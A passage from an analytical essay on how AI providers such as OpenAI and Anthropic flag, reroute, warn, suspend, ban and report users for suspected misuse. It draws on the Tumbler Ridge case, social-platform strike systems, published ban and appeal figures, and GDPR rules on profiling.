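Country blocks can also make innocent users look suspicious. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, and the state propagandists it caught there used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to get around the block. An Iranian dissident who wants to use Claude may have to do the same. Both break Anthropic's location rules, but using a VPN isn't evidence that the dissident works for the state. Anthropic can require identity checks when it detects signs of access from unsupported countries. These checks might expose an account reseller, but they could endanger a dissident.

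A provider can limit guilt by association by using links to decide which accounts to examine, then restricting an account only if its own activity shows evidence of misuse. American police generally need similar individual suspicion before they search someone. Requiring this evidence would protect most of the tester's colleagues and the students, but it would be less effective against campaigns in which every account's activity looks harmless. In those cases, the provider would need a very specific link, such as the Bangladeshi operator's program.

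Even when a provider finds a specific link between accounts, it can be hard to decide which ones to ban. In one case in Anthropic's report, a small team of freelancers in Russia used Claude to develop software for a swarm of attack drones. Anthropic found nine accounts associated with the team, eight of which had done only ordinary freelance work. It banned accounts associated with the team but didn't specify whether these included those eight. Leaving them open would have given the drone developers an easy way to continue if they also controlled those accounts, but closing them would have punished any colleagues who used them and had nothing to do with the drones.

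## What happens to a user with a high score

A provider can respond to suspicion in several ways besides closing an account. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI also lists warnings, suspensions and restrictions on the model's most advanced security functions, and it can quietly send a request to a weaker model. In the most serious cases, it reports the user to the police. The table lists the responses from mildest to most severe.

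| Response | Who or what decides at OpenAI | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Not published | The suspected violation and its possible consequences |
| Weaker model | The automated monitor | The GPT-5.3-Codex card mentions no notice |
| More cautious model | A risk assessment of the account | The overview of GPT-6 Astra mentions no notice |
| Identity check | Frequent use of high-risk functions triggers it | That they must verify their identity to keep those functions |
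| Temporary loss of access | Automatic thresholds, with human review before OpenAI suspends a single end user | An error code |
| Ban | Trained reviewers | That they have lost access, and possibly why |
| Report to police | Trained reviewers, with mental health and behavioural experts in difficult cases | OpenAI makes no promise to tell them |

How soon a human reviewer gets involved depends on the subject. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff assess the accounts and conversations that its systems flag for possible violence. In Codex, software does most of the analysis and staff read only some high-risk cases. The security tester may therefore deal only with software until the penalties become serious.

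### Warnings, weaker models and hidden caution

A mistaken warning takes a few minutes of the tester's time and causes some worry. A warning also lets users explain themselves if they were honest, or stop if they were careless. OpenAI considers past violations when it chooses a penalty, according to its *Transparency & content moderation*. If a mistaken warning counts as a past violation, the next mistaken flag could bring the tester a much harsher penalty.

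Rerouting is harder to notice. When GPT-5.3-Codex launched in February 2026, OpenAI sent some high-risk traffic to a less capable model. A criminal then gets a weaker assistant and no error message to learn from, but so does the tester. OpenAI didn't name the substitute, but even GPT-5.3-Codex's predecessor completed only eight of 15 scenarios in simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with 12 for GPT-5.3-Codex. If the weaker model misses a flaw that the stronger one would have found, the tester may tell the client that the server is safe.

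A notice would prevent that mistake, but it would also help criminals work out which requests set off the monitor. As a compromise, the provider could show which model wrote each answer without explaining the switch. A criminal could still find the trigger by trial and error, but that takes many attempts, which the provider can count in an account-level score.

Anthropic can keep the same model but change its instructions. If a classifier detects a possible attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can add text to Claude's *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's messages. This change responds to the current request, so it need not affect the user's next one.

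GPT-6 Astra is stricter with users flagged as "potentially high risk." OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company trained the model with an adjustable *refusal boundary*, the line between requests it answers and requests it declines. If the tester asks for an explanation of a published flaw and a scanner that looks for it, Astra might provide both to an ordinary account but only the explanation to a flagged one.

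This is much milder than a ban, since the tester can still debug code and draft contracts, but a mistake could go uncorrected for longer. OpenAI doesn't mention in the overview whether it tells these users, and the tester can't easily tell whether a refusal was caused by the request or by the account's record. Honest people who get an unexpected refusal often reword the question. The provider may treat repeated rewording as an attempt to get past its safeguards, so a wrong flag could lead users to act in ways that make the flag seem correct.

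The phrase "potentially high risk" suggests that OpenAI makes this change before it is confident about the user. This is reasonable in principle because a smaller penalty needs less evidence. But if users don't know about the penalty, they can't report mistakes, and the provider will probably underestimate how many it makes.

### Trusted access as positive scoring

Providers use the same kind of judgement in trusted access programs to allow users more. In OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, evidence of legitimate security work counts in the user's favour.

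OpenAI's original rule, which made frequent users of high-risk security functions verify their identity, let the tester turn a worrying record into a credential.

OpenAI has since narrowed what each approval covers. According to its *Cybersecurity checks*, approval for Daybreak Blue, which gives access to vetted defenders, covers only a specific combination of person or service, workspace or project, model, and product. Daybreak Red requires separate approval, and proving one's identity doesn't give access to the specialist models.

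Applicants have to show more than their identity. OpenAI limits the programme to legitimate, defensive and authorised work, such as penetration testing or taking malware apart to study it. Anthropic's questions about the applicant's organisation and clients serve a similar purpose. The checks work mainly by making lying riskier and harder, because a criminal who gives a real name is easier to prosecute and one who gives a false name has to get it past the vetting.

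They can separate the two groups quite well and still harm honest people who don't take part. Suppose that 1,000 honest testers and 100 criminals have accounts with many security flags. Criminals hold about 9% of these accounts. Now suppose that 800 of the testers and two of the criminals pass verification:

| Group | Honest testers | Criminals | Share who are criminals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, before the programme | 1,000 | 100 | 9% |
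| Verified | 800 | 2 | 0.25% |
| Not verified | 200 | 98 | 33% |

The provider now has good reason to worry less about the verified accounts. It also has more reason to suspect the 200 unverified testers than before the programme existed, although their behaviour hasn't changed.

Those 200 probably include many self-employed testers, since only organisations can join Anthropic's tier for authorised penetration testing. Others are likely to be students, people without an identity document that the provider accepts, and researchers in countries where the provider doesn't offer its service. Volunteers who look for flaws in free software at weekends may not bother with the paperwork, which a large company can assign to somebody.

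Some researchers will not apply because they work under a pseudonym. Someone who exposes flaws in a government's surveillance software has good reason not to give a company both their name and a record of every exploit they have studied. OpenAI uses an outside vendor for identity checks, so applicants have to trust that vendor as well.

Verification also means that the provider scores the person rather than the account. This helps the provider recognise a banned criminal who returns, but it also makes it harder for an honest user to escape a wrong decision. Customers of GPT-6 Cyber, a specialist model, must also list the network addresses they will connect from. This makes a stolen key much less useful and gives OpenAI more information about where the work takes place.

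Trusted access doesn't automatically include zero data retention, so a consultancy must arrange that separately if it doesn't want OpenAI to store descriptions of its clients' unfixed flaws.

OpenAI can still warn or remove approved users who frequently ask for help with harmful actions, so the tester gives up anonymity and is still monitored as closely as before.

### Suspensions and bans

When OpenAI suspends a business's API access to a model, the business's software receives an error with the code "cyber_policy". OpenAI mentions a seven-day period, after which access presumably returns.

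If the business sends safety identifiers, OpenAI may suspend only the end user responsible, after human review and warnings. OpenAI doesn't mention human review before it suspends a whole organisation, and says it may limit access "while activity is reviewed". A suspension that affects all of the organisation's users may therefore begin before anyone has checked the evidence.

Large businesses are the most likely to reach the threshold because of an end user's misuse. Suppose one end user in 5,000 persistently asks for malware, and one such person is enough to reach the threshold. A start-up with 100 end users has about a 2% chance of having at least one, while a business with 10,000 has about an 86% chance. Safety identifiers largely solve this problem, but they also give OpenAI a way to keep records on people who may not know that the service they use runs on its model.

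Customers with zero data retention face the same suspensions and also *request-level blocking*, in which OpenAI stops individual requests that it classifies as potentially suspicious. The resulting error can arrive partway through an answer. If an agent is repairing a client's server when this happens, the tester may have to work out which changes the agent finished.

A ban is slower to undo and covers everything the account does. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a relatively coarse-grained tool" because its monitor is likely to flag some valuable security work along with harmful work. A security tester banned over one misjudged exploit would also lose access for writing reports and preparing invoices. OpenAI can instead remove only the advanced security functions, and Anthropic built a way to disable Claude's computer-use tool, which lets the model operate a computer, for accounts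 that show signs of misuse.

OpenAI says it has a "zero-tolerance policy" for violence. When reviewers find an offence that warrants a ban, the company aims to remove the user's access immediately. It may also close the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user normally discovers the ban, but OpenAI says only that it "may notify" people of its reasons. A successful appeal doesn't make up for work the user missed while banned.

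A ban does not make a dangerous person less dangerous. They can open a new account or switch to another company's model, and the provider may then lose track of them. A Canadian law enforcement source told Mother Jones (2026) that the ban in the Tumbler Ridge case looked like an attempt to limit corporate risk.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated review system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in British Columbia. Over several days, she had described scenarios involving gun violence, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). About a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought the messages pointed to possible real violence and urged leaders to alert Canadian police. The leaders decided not to, and OpenAI banned the account.

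OpenAI applied different tests to the ban and the referral. Breaking the usage policy was enough for a ban, but a referral required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canadian ministers that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI also told The Wall Street Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress that unnecessary police involvement can cause.

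On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and a teacher at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge before killing herself. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) two days later. After the police released her name, the company discovered that she had opened a second ChatGPT account, which its system for detecting returning banned users had missed.

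People still disagree about how OpenAI made its decision. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports on 30 lawsuits filed in September by people who were at the school. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended calling the police, but that the public relations team overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that public relations played any part and said the head of that team wasn't involved. One complaint makes the central allegation "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something the plaintiff believes but doesn't know first-hand. None of the June 2025 chats had become public when Mother Jones examined the case in April, so outsiders couldn't judge how specific the threats were.

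British Columbia is also suing OpenAI for failing to notify the police, its attorney general announced in *Attorney General's statement on B.C. filing legal action against OpenAI* (Rossland Telegraph, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised to the town for not alerting the police. The province's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW.

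In a letter to the ministers 16 days after the shooting, OpenAI described a looser standard for referrals. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for the company to see a possible risk of imminent violence. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if it discovered the account under the new rules. She also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of its automated systems' thresholds.

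Some of these changes seem to have come before the shooting, since O'Leary dated the work with experts on the criteria to "several months ago". If the looser standard was already in force by February, OpenAI apparently hadn't used it to recheck the accounts it had banned for violence under the old one. Such a recheck would be a fairly easy precaution whenever a provider changes its criteria, because staff have already reviewed those accounts once, but the provider would have to keep the conversations for longer.

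OpenAI's wording on reporting users to the police has become firmer. In August 2025, it said it "may refer" cases to the police if they involved an imminent threat. By April 2026, it said "we notify law enforcement" when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk.

### How low the threshold should be

The best argument for reporting more cases is that the company may be the only one who knows about a threat. Friends and strangers can report a threat posted on social media, but a conversation with a chatbot is normally private. People planning violence also don't always write down a date and a place, so a rule that requires those details will miss some of them.

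A report also lets someone combine the chats with other evidence. Canadian police had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns. They had once removed guns and later returned them, although these weren't the guns used in the attack. Neither OpenAI nor the police had both this history and the chats. Mother Jones describes how threat assessment teams, which combine mental health and police expertise, gather this sort of information before deciding how to intervene.

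The main argument against a lower threshold is the number of innocent people it would affect. "We know that this kind of monitoring produces lots of false alarms," Michael German, a former FBI agent and civil liberties advocate, told the magazine. ChatGPT had more than 800 million users at the time. Suppose that 80 of them discuss a planned attack in a given year, and compare two invented thresholds:

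| Threshold | Attackers reported | Harmless people reported | Share of reports that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 24 of 80 | 800 | 2.9% |
| Loose | 64 of 80 | 8,000 | 0.8% |

The loose threshold finds 40 more attackers and leads to 7,200 more mistaken reports, or 180 for each extra attacker. If the police can stop only a quarter of those attacks, there are 720 more mistaken reports for each attack prevented.

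Whether preventing a school shooting justifies 720 mistakes depends mostly on how the police respond to a report. If they quietly check their records, the mistakes seem well justified. If they carry out an armed raid, the mistakes probably do too much harm, since a raid can traumatise a family or get someone killed.

Checking the records could make the second step much more accurate. Under the loose threshold, the odds that a reported person is planning an attack are 1 to 125. Suppose that a history of police visits and gun removals is 50 times as common among attackers as among harmless people who get reported. For someone with that history, the odds rise to 50 to 125, a probability of about 29%. That would justify a much closer look. But the same reasoning makes people with a mental illness look more dangerous if police have visited them during a crisis, even if they have never threatened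 anyone.

Even a correct report may not prevent an attack. German pointed to many cases where police failed to respond appropriately to a warning. In Tumbler Ridge, the police already had several warnings, so it's hard to know whether one from OpenAI would have changed the outcome. It might have led only to another visit, or persuaded somebody to review the whole history.

A lower threshold would also make false threats more useful to bullies. Futurism mentions the risk of *swatting*, in which someone impersonates a victim and makes threats so that armed police raid the victim's home. Someone who stole the tester's password could do this by typing a few messages. The provider should therefore check for signs of a stolen account before it gives the police a name, although an imminent threat may leave little time to do so.

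Some conversations will produce no flag to refer, whatever the threshold, because nobody monitors them. An AI industry source told Mother Jones that companies often sell business accounts with a promise to examine them only in exceptional circumstances.

The lawsuits give providers a reason to report too much. A family can sue over an attack that a company failed to report, but someone who gets a pointless visit from the police may never learn that a chatbot conversation prompted it. If providers report too much, most of their reports may go unused, as happens with banks, where the police follow up on only a small share of suspicious activity reports.

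Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the case shows the danger of letting AI companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy argues against simply requiring companies to monitor private conversations and report them, because of the risks to privacy and to rights under Canada's Charter. It favours broader rules on how companies design chatbots and their safeguards. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, introduced in June 2026, would set safety requirements for AI chatbots and create a commission to enforce them.

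A loose threshold is easiest to defend if a report goes first to a threat assessment team, which can close a weak case without sending an officer to the person's home. The team could also tell the provider which reports were useful. Without that feedback, OpenAI can count how many people it refers but can't tell whether its new criteria identify more attackers or mostly frighten more innocent people.

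## How records expire and how users appeal

Few flagged users come close to being referred to the police. Most of those with a complaint have a wrong or outdated record that needs to be corrected or to expire. Social platforms have counted strikes against accounts for years, so their rules and mistakes are a useful guide to how AI providers could limit such records.

### YouTube's expiring strikes

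YouTube normally responds to a first violation with a warning. The next violation brings a strike, which blocks uploads for a week. A second strike within 90 days blocks uploads for two weeks, and after a third, YouTube may close the channel permanently. Each strike expires 90 days after YouTube issues it. The owner gets an email explaining what YouTube removed, which policy it broke and what to do next. For severe abuse, YouTube sometimes closes a channel without warning.

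A channel that gets a strike every 50 days never has more than two active strikes, because each strike expires after 90 days and the third comes 100 days after the first. It could get about seven strikes a year without reaching the limit. YouTube can still close a channel for repeated violations, which prevents this but makes the rule less predictable.

On YouTube, a warning can last longer than a strike, which expires by itself. When YouTube introduced warnings in 2019, each channel got only one and it never reset, according to YouTube's *Making our strikes system clear and consistent*. Creators can now clear a warning by taking a short course on the policy they broke and then following that policy for 90 days, according to YouTube's *An update to Community Guidelines warnings*. Those who skip the course apparently keep the warning.

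### Meta's change to its penalties

Facebook used to quickly impose long penalties, such as 30-day blocks on posting, but its owner, Meta, relaxed this policy in February 2023. Bickert (2023), in *How We’re Improving Facebook’s Penalty System*, explained that Facebook would still remove posts that broke its rules, but would typically restrict accounts only from the seventh violation. Before that, users would get warnings and explanations. Serious violations, such as those involving terrorism or child exploitation, would still have immediate consequences.

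Meta admitted that it sometimes punished people by mistake, for example, when someone jokingly posted "I'm on my way to kidnap you" before taking a friend to dinner. The long blocks also made persistent offenders harder to spot, presumably because an account that can't post can't collect more strikes.

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions independently, had pushed for the change. It welcomed the change, having long complained that the old penalties could be "disproportionate and opaque" (Oversight Board, 2023).

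Meta's strikes now expire after a year. Once every 12 months, users can also erase a first strike by completing a short course, unless the violation was among the most serious. Meta's *Expanding our focus on better explaining our policies* (2024) describes how the company extended this option from professional creators to everyone on Facebook and began offering it on Instagram.

The Oversight Board still found serious problems in June 2026, in its first decision about a permanent ban. *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) concerned an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers who had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board agreed with the ban but criticised how Meta had reached it. Meta reviewed the threats only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. It had already restricted the account ten times, but each restriction only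 stopped the user from broadcasting live and so did nothing to prevent the threats, which were ordinary posts.

The decision also shows that even published rules can confuse users. One Meta page gave five strikes as the threshold for a 30-day restriction on posting, and another gave ten. Meta hasn't published all the penalties it uses on Instagram.

The Board received more than 750 eligible public comments on the case. Many came from banned users who didn't understand the reason for their ban or thought it was wrong. Some said strangers had taken over their accounts, and others said Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. The comments show what kinds of mistakes a published strike system can leave uncorrected, but not how common those mistakes are, because the commenters chose to write in.

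### Facebook's hidden trust score

Facebook was much less open about the trustworthiness scores it also gave users. The Washington Post reported in August 2018 that the company had begun to predict these scores on a scale from zero to one. Some people were reporting true news stories as false because they disagreed with them, and Facebook wanted to give their reports less weight. If fact-checkers agreed with someone's earlier reports, that person's later ones could count for more.

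Facebook called the newspaper's headline misleading and denied having a single, central reputation score. It said it had only built a process to stop people from flagging news indiscriminately. But users couldn't see how Facebook rated them, and the company didn't publish all the signals it used, to keep people from gaming them.

A hidden score is easier to defend when it has little effect on the user. If Facebook scored a user wrongly, that user's reports counted for less, but a wrong risk rating at OpenAI can keep a security tester from getting useful answers.

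Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States in 2025, so the score has lost much of its original purpose there. The company doesn't seem to have said whether it still rates users' reports.

### Whether warnings change behaviour

Platforms' own figures make warnings look very effective. YouTube reported in 2019 that 94% of those who received a first strike never got a second. It later reported that more than 80% of creators who received a warning never broke its rules again. According to Bickert, nearly 80% of Facebook users with few strikes did not break the rules again in the next 60 days.

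The companies gave no comparison group for any of these figures, so we don't know how many users would have stopped anyway. Even if warnings had no effect, an innocent user who posts 100 times in 60 days would have a 90% chance of getting no further flags from a monitor that wrongly flags one in 1,000 of their posts. Other users will have no further violations because they have left the platform.

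Meta found that people who erased a first strike by taking its short course became less likely to break the same policy again. It also found a 15% increase in people who felt they understood its policies better. This evidence has a similar weakness, because users choose whether to take the course, and those who finish it probably care more about the rules to begin with.

Randomised trials, which deal with this problem, have found smaller effects. For *Short of Suspension* (2021), Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues found Twitter users who had used hateful language and followed an account that Twitter had suspended, and warned some of them that they could lose their accounts too. The warnings reduced hateful language by up to 10% in the following week, but the effect faded within a month. In *Reconsidering Tweets* (2022), Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico tested a prompt that asked people to think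 again before posting something offensive. Users who could receive the prompt posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than the control group.

The evidence on explanations is weaker. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert studied 32 million Reddit posts for *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019) and found that users who got an explanation for a removed post were less likely to have later posts removed. The researchers didn't assign the explanations at random, so communities that explain removals may also differ in other ways.

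Warnings therefore seem to help a little, at least with offensive speech. They may do less against AI misuse, since few people who ask for ransomware have misunderstood a policy. They also won't reduce false flags on the security tester, who isn't breaking a rule. A warning would be more useful to the tester if it explained how to apply for trusted access.

An AI provider could test this fairly easily by randomly giving half of the users with minor flags a detailed explanation and the other half a generic one. Reviewers would then judge both groups' later requests without knowing which explanation each user got. Counting only the monitor's flags would be misleading, because some users might learn to evade the monitor while continuing the misuse.

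### How long AI providers keep flags

When a user deletes a conversation, Anthropic normally removes it from its systems within 30 days. If its automated systems flag the conversation as violating the usage policy, Anthropic can keep the text for up to two years and the safety classification scores for up to seven, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives the same periods for business customers. In 2024, Anthropic said it kept safety classification scores for seven years for all its products and did not limit this to flagged conversations, so the current policy looks narrower.

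An automated flag is enough to trigger the longer retention periods. If only 0.9% of flagged requests were misuse, as in the earlier example of rare misuse, more than 99% of the scores kept this long would belong to harmless requests.

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags the tester's scan in January 2027. Anthropic could keep the conversation until January 2029 and the score until January 2034. In the five years between those dates, nobody could check the score against the text unless Anthropic had kept the text for another reason, such as a legal dispute.

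A strike can count towards a penalty for 90 days on YouTube and for one year on Meta. Anthropic's seven-year limit is on how long it stores a score, and it doesn't explain in these policies how long an old score can affect a decision about an account. For example, it might ignore scores after a month and keep them only to measure how well its classifiers work. OpenAI gives no exact period for its notes on self-harm and violence.

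If providers kept the text as long as the score, reviewers could correct old mistakes, but providers would also be storing private conversations for seven years. It is probably better to stop counting a score against the user once the provider has deleted the conversation behind it. Some offenders could then wait until their old violations stopped counting, so a provider might make an exception for serious violations that a person had confirmed before the text was deleted.

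### Notice and appeals

Anthropic warns users when it believes their prompts break its usage policy. API customers get warnings based on violations across their whole account, so a business may have to find out which of its users caused them. Someone who disagrees with a warning can email the company. To appeal a ban, a user has to log in to the banned account and fill out a form. The form goes to Anthropic's Safeguards team, which also designs and runs the detection systems, so the team has the expertise to recognise a false flag but isn't independent.

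OpenAI tells users to look in their warning, suspension or closure notice for the reason and a link to appeal, although its general moderation policy doesn't guarantee a reason. An appeal can include an explanation of the activity, the dates of any suspected break-in and the steps the user has taken to secure the account. OpenAI doesn't specify whether a person reviews every appeal, or whether that person was involved in the original decision.

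At both companies, users appeal actions they can see, such as a warning or a closed account. Neither company describes a way to appeal a high internal score, a switch to a weaker model or a more cautious version of Astra. The tester could have a harmful record for years without receiving anything to appeal.

### Anthropic's ban figures

Anthropic publishes the number of account bans, appeals and overturned bans. The table combines data from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025), its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and the January and July 2026 updates of the same page.

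| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned per 100 appeals | Overturned per 1,000 bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 | 3.7 |

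In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned about eight times as many accounts as in the previous six months and overturned about 25 times as many bans. It may have made more mistakes, become more willing to correct them, or banned more people for reasons that are easy to disprove. It may also have changed which bans it counts, since the two 2025 reports mention only violations of the usage policy, while the 2026 updates also mention the terms of service and the rules on supported regions.

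The share of successful appeals isn't an error rate for bans, because it depends on who appeals and how well Anthropic reviews the appeals. 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, took the low success rate as a sign that Anthropic would rather ban ten thousand innocent people than miss one offender. Nearly 90% of appeals failed, but that doesn't establish either this claim or the opposite one, that the bans were correct.

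If Anthropic overturns only bans that were wrong, the number of wrongful bans is:

wrongful bans = bans overturned / (share of wrongly banned users who appeal × share of their appeals that succeed)

The table applies this to the 42,000 bans overturned in the first half of 2026. The percentages in the first two columns are invented.

| Wrongly banned users who appeal | Their appeals that succeed | Wrongful bans | Share of all bans |
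|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 42,000 | 0.4% |
| 40% | 75% | 140,000 | 1.2% |
| 20% | 30% | 700,000 | 6.1% |

All three rows fit the published figures. Many innocent people won't appeal, because opening an account with another company is easier. Others may not notice the ban, or may expect to lose the appeal.

Banning fake accounts also makes the error rate per ban look lower without making the system fairer to real people, because someone who runs thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal each ban. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026) reports that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. Those accounts would make up only 0.2% of the 11.4 million bans, and Anthropic doesn't publish how many of the rest were fake.

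A ban for using Claude from an unsupported region can be correct under Anthropic's rules even if the user did nothing harmful. In October 2026, people with Russian passports complained that Anthropic had banned them after they verified their identity, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026). Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reports that one was a paying subscriber in New Zealand. Anthropic hadn't confirmed that nationality was the reason. If it was, these bans would be errors under a rule about where people live, but not under a rule about which passport they hold.

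Social platforms reverse a far larger share of the decisions that users challenge than Anthropic does. The European Commission counted 165 million appeals under the EU's Digital Services Act, 30% of them successful. Maynard analysed large platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 on a personal blog and found that the platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the complaints they ruled on. Most of these complaints went to TikTok, Meta and Google, and they concern single posts as well as accounts, so the higher rates don't show that Anthropic makes fewer mistakes or is worse at admitting them.

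In its European figures, OpenAI counts some warnings as suspensions and may record several actions for one piece of content, according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. Adding up the suspensions would therefore overstate how many people lost access.

### The dispute over notice

A detailed ban notice carries the same risk as a published strike limit or a notice of rerouting, because offenders can use it to work out what to change.

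But an innocent user needs much of the same information. Suppose Anthropic bans the tester after 2,000 requests and gives only "cyber misuse" as the reason. The tester might have contracts with five clients and wouldn't know which contract to send. If Anthropic also gave the date of the scan, the tester could send the right one and probably settle the appeal in one email.

Secrecy also works better against individuals than against organised groups. Suppose an operator opens 100 fake accounts, half with one kind of payment card and half with another. If the provider bans 40 of the first group and five of the second, the operator learns which cards look suspicious without reading any notices. A user with only one account can't run this experiment. Request-level blocks are also hard to keep secret, because a refusal shows that something in the request was a problem.

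Providers have a stronger case for secrecy when a detector depends on a rare clue, such as the fixed batches of headlines that exposed the operator in Bangladesh. Revealing that clue could make the detector useless within a day, and few innocent users would need to know it. Providers also have good reason to delay notice when it could endanger someone or interfere with a police investigation.

Unexplained decisions cause other problems. In *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review*, Skeadas, Ferentinos and colleagues argue that users come to resent platforms that act like "faceless bureaucracies". An honest user who can't find out what went wrong may also avoid any subject that seems risky, even if the policy allows it.

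### Notice, independent review and audits

Providers can avoid much of this conflict by revealing the alleged violation but not the method of detection. A notice could include the policy, the date, the product, and whether software or a person made the decision. The Oversight Board recommends most of this, along with a page where users can check their past violations and the status of their appeals, even after a ban. If the account may have been stolen, the provider should probably also send the notice to an older email address, since the thief may have changed the current one.

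An appeal also has to add something the original decision lacked, because, as the Oversight Board points out, running the same case through the same automated process tends to produce the same answer. The Board wants users to be able to explain themselves in writing and companies to prioritize human review of borderline cases. A user could then submit evidence the first monitor didn't have, such as a contract from a client.

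An independent reviewer could examine details that are too sensitive to show the user. European law lets users take some disputes with platforms to outside bodies such as Appeals Centre Europe. More than three-quarters of the centre's early decisions went against the platforms, according to Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. That figure includes cases users won by default because the platform didn't send the disputed content, so it isn't the platforms' error rate.

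Account bans are especially hard for outsiders to review. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) reports that platforms are "unable or unwilling" to supply the content in the vast majority of suspension cases. The Oversight Board's rules don't let it take appeals from banned users, and it heard the case about the journalist only because Meta referred it. A reviewer of AI bans would need access to private conversations, which seems acceptable if the banned user agrees and the reviewer keeps them confidential.

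Audits can find mistakes that nobody appeals. European law already requires audits of the largest platforms, and KPMG found that auditors gave more negative opinions on content moderation duties, especially complaint handling, than on any others. But checking that a company has a proper complaints process doesn't measure how often it bans the wrong people.

To measure that, a provider could draw 1,000 bans at random and have reviewers decide each case again without seeing the original verdict. If 12 were wrong, the estimated error rate would be 1.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6% to 2.1%. For 11.4 million bans, that means roughly 70,000 to 240,000 mistakes. The provider should report fake accounts, regional bans and misuse separately, because a low error rate for fake accounts could hide a high one for security testers.

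Reviewers still couldn't settle the tester's case from the conversation alone. They could ask every user in the sample for evidence, but some wouldn't reply and some criminals would send forgeries. An honest audit would therefore need a third category for unresolved cases, and that category might be the largest for penetration testing.

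## European law on profiling and automated decisions

A security tester in Europe who gets a wrong risk rating has some rights that don't depend on the provider's appeal form. Most come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which also binds American companies that offer services to people in the EU. The most useful GDPR rulings so far concern credit ratings and drivers accused of fraud, so applying them to a chatbot account involves some guesswork.

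### Whether a misuse score is profiling

Article 4(4) of the GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate "certain personal aspects relating to a natural person", such as reliability or behaviour. An account-level misuse score easily fits this definition because software calculates it from the user's prompts to estimate whether the provider can trust the user. The score is still profiling if the provider calls it a tier or a signal.

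It is less clear whether a verdict on a single request counts as profiling. A monitor that labels a prompt as high-risk dual use evaluates the text, and the label would be the same whoever sent it. A provider that then discards the label has hardly evaluated the sender, but one that stores it with the account and adds it to other labels has done so. A plain strike count records events and doesn't predict anything by itself, but it is probably profiling too, because providers use it to decide how far to trust someone.

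The GDPR protects people, not companies. A self-employed tester's account is clearly about a person, but a rating for a consultancy's shared account may not be about any particular employee. Safety identifiers fall in between, because OpenAI may know an end user only by a scrambled code. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), held in *EDPS v SRB* (2025) that coded data can be personal for one company and not for another, depending on whether each can reasonably identify the person. Prompts often contain names, CVs and email signatures, so a provider would be unwise to assume that using a code keeps its scores outside the GDPR.

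Profiling is legal if the provider has a valid ground for it, which is likely to be *legitimate interests*. This ground requires weighing the provider's reasons against the user's rights. The GDPR's recitals, which guide its interpretation, mention fraud prevention and network security as legitimate interests, so looking for phishing and malware is fairly easy to justify. The provider must still keep its data accurate and delete what it no longer needs. It would have trouble defending a score that it kept for years after deleting the conversation behind it. A user can also object to the profiling, and the provider then needs compelling reasons to continue.

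### When a score is itself a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts some decisions that software makes alone. The CJEU set out three conditions for the article to apply in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal effect on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a company can breach it even if nobody complains.

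SCHUFA is a German agency that sells credit scores. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency what it knew about her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

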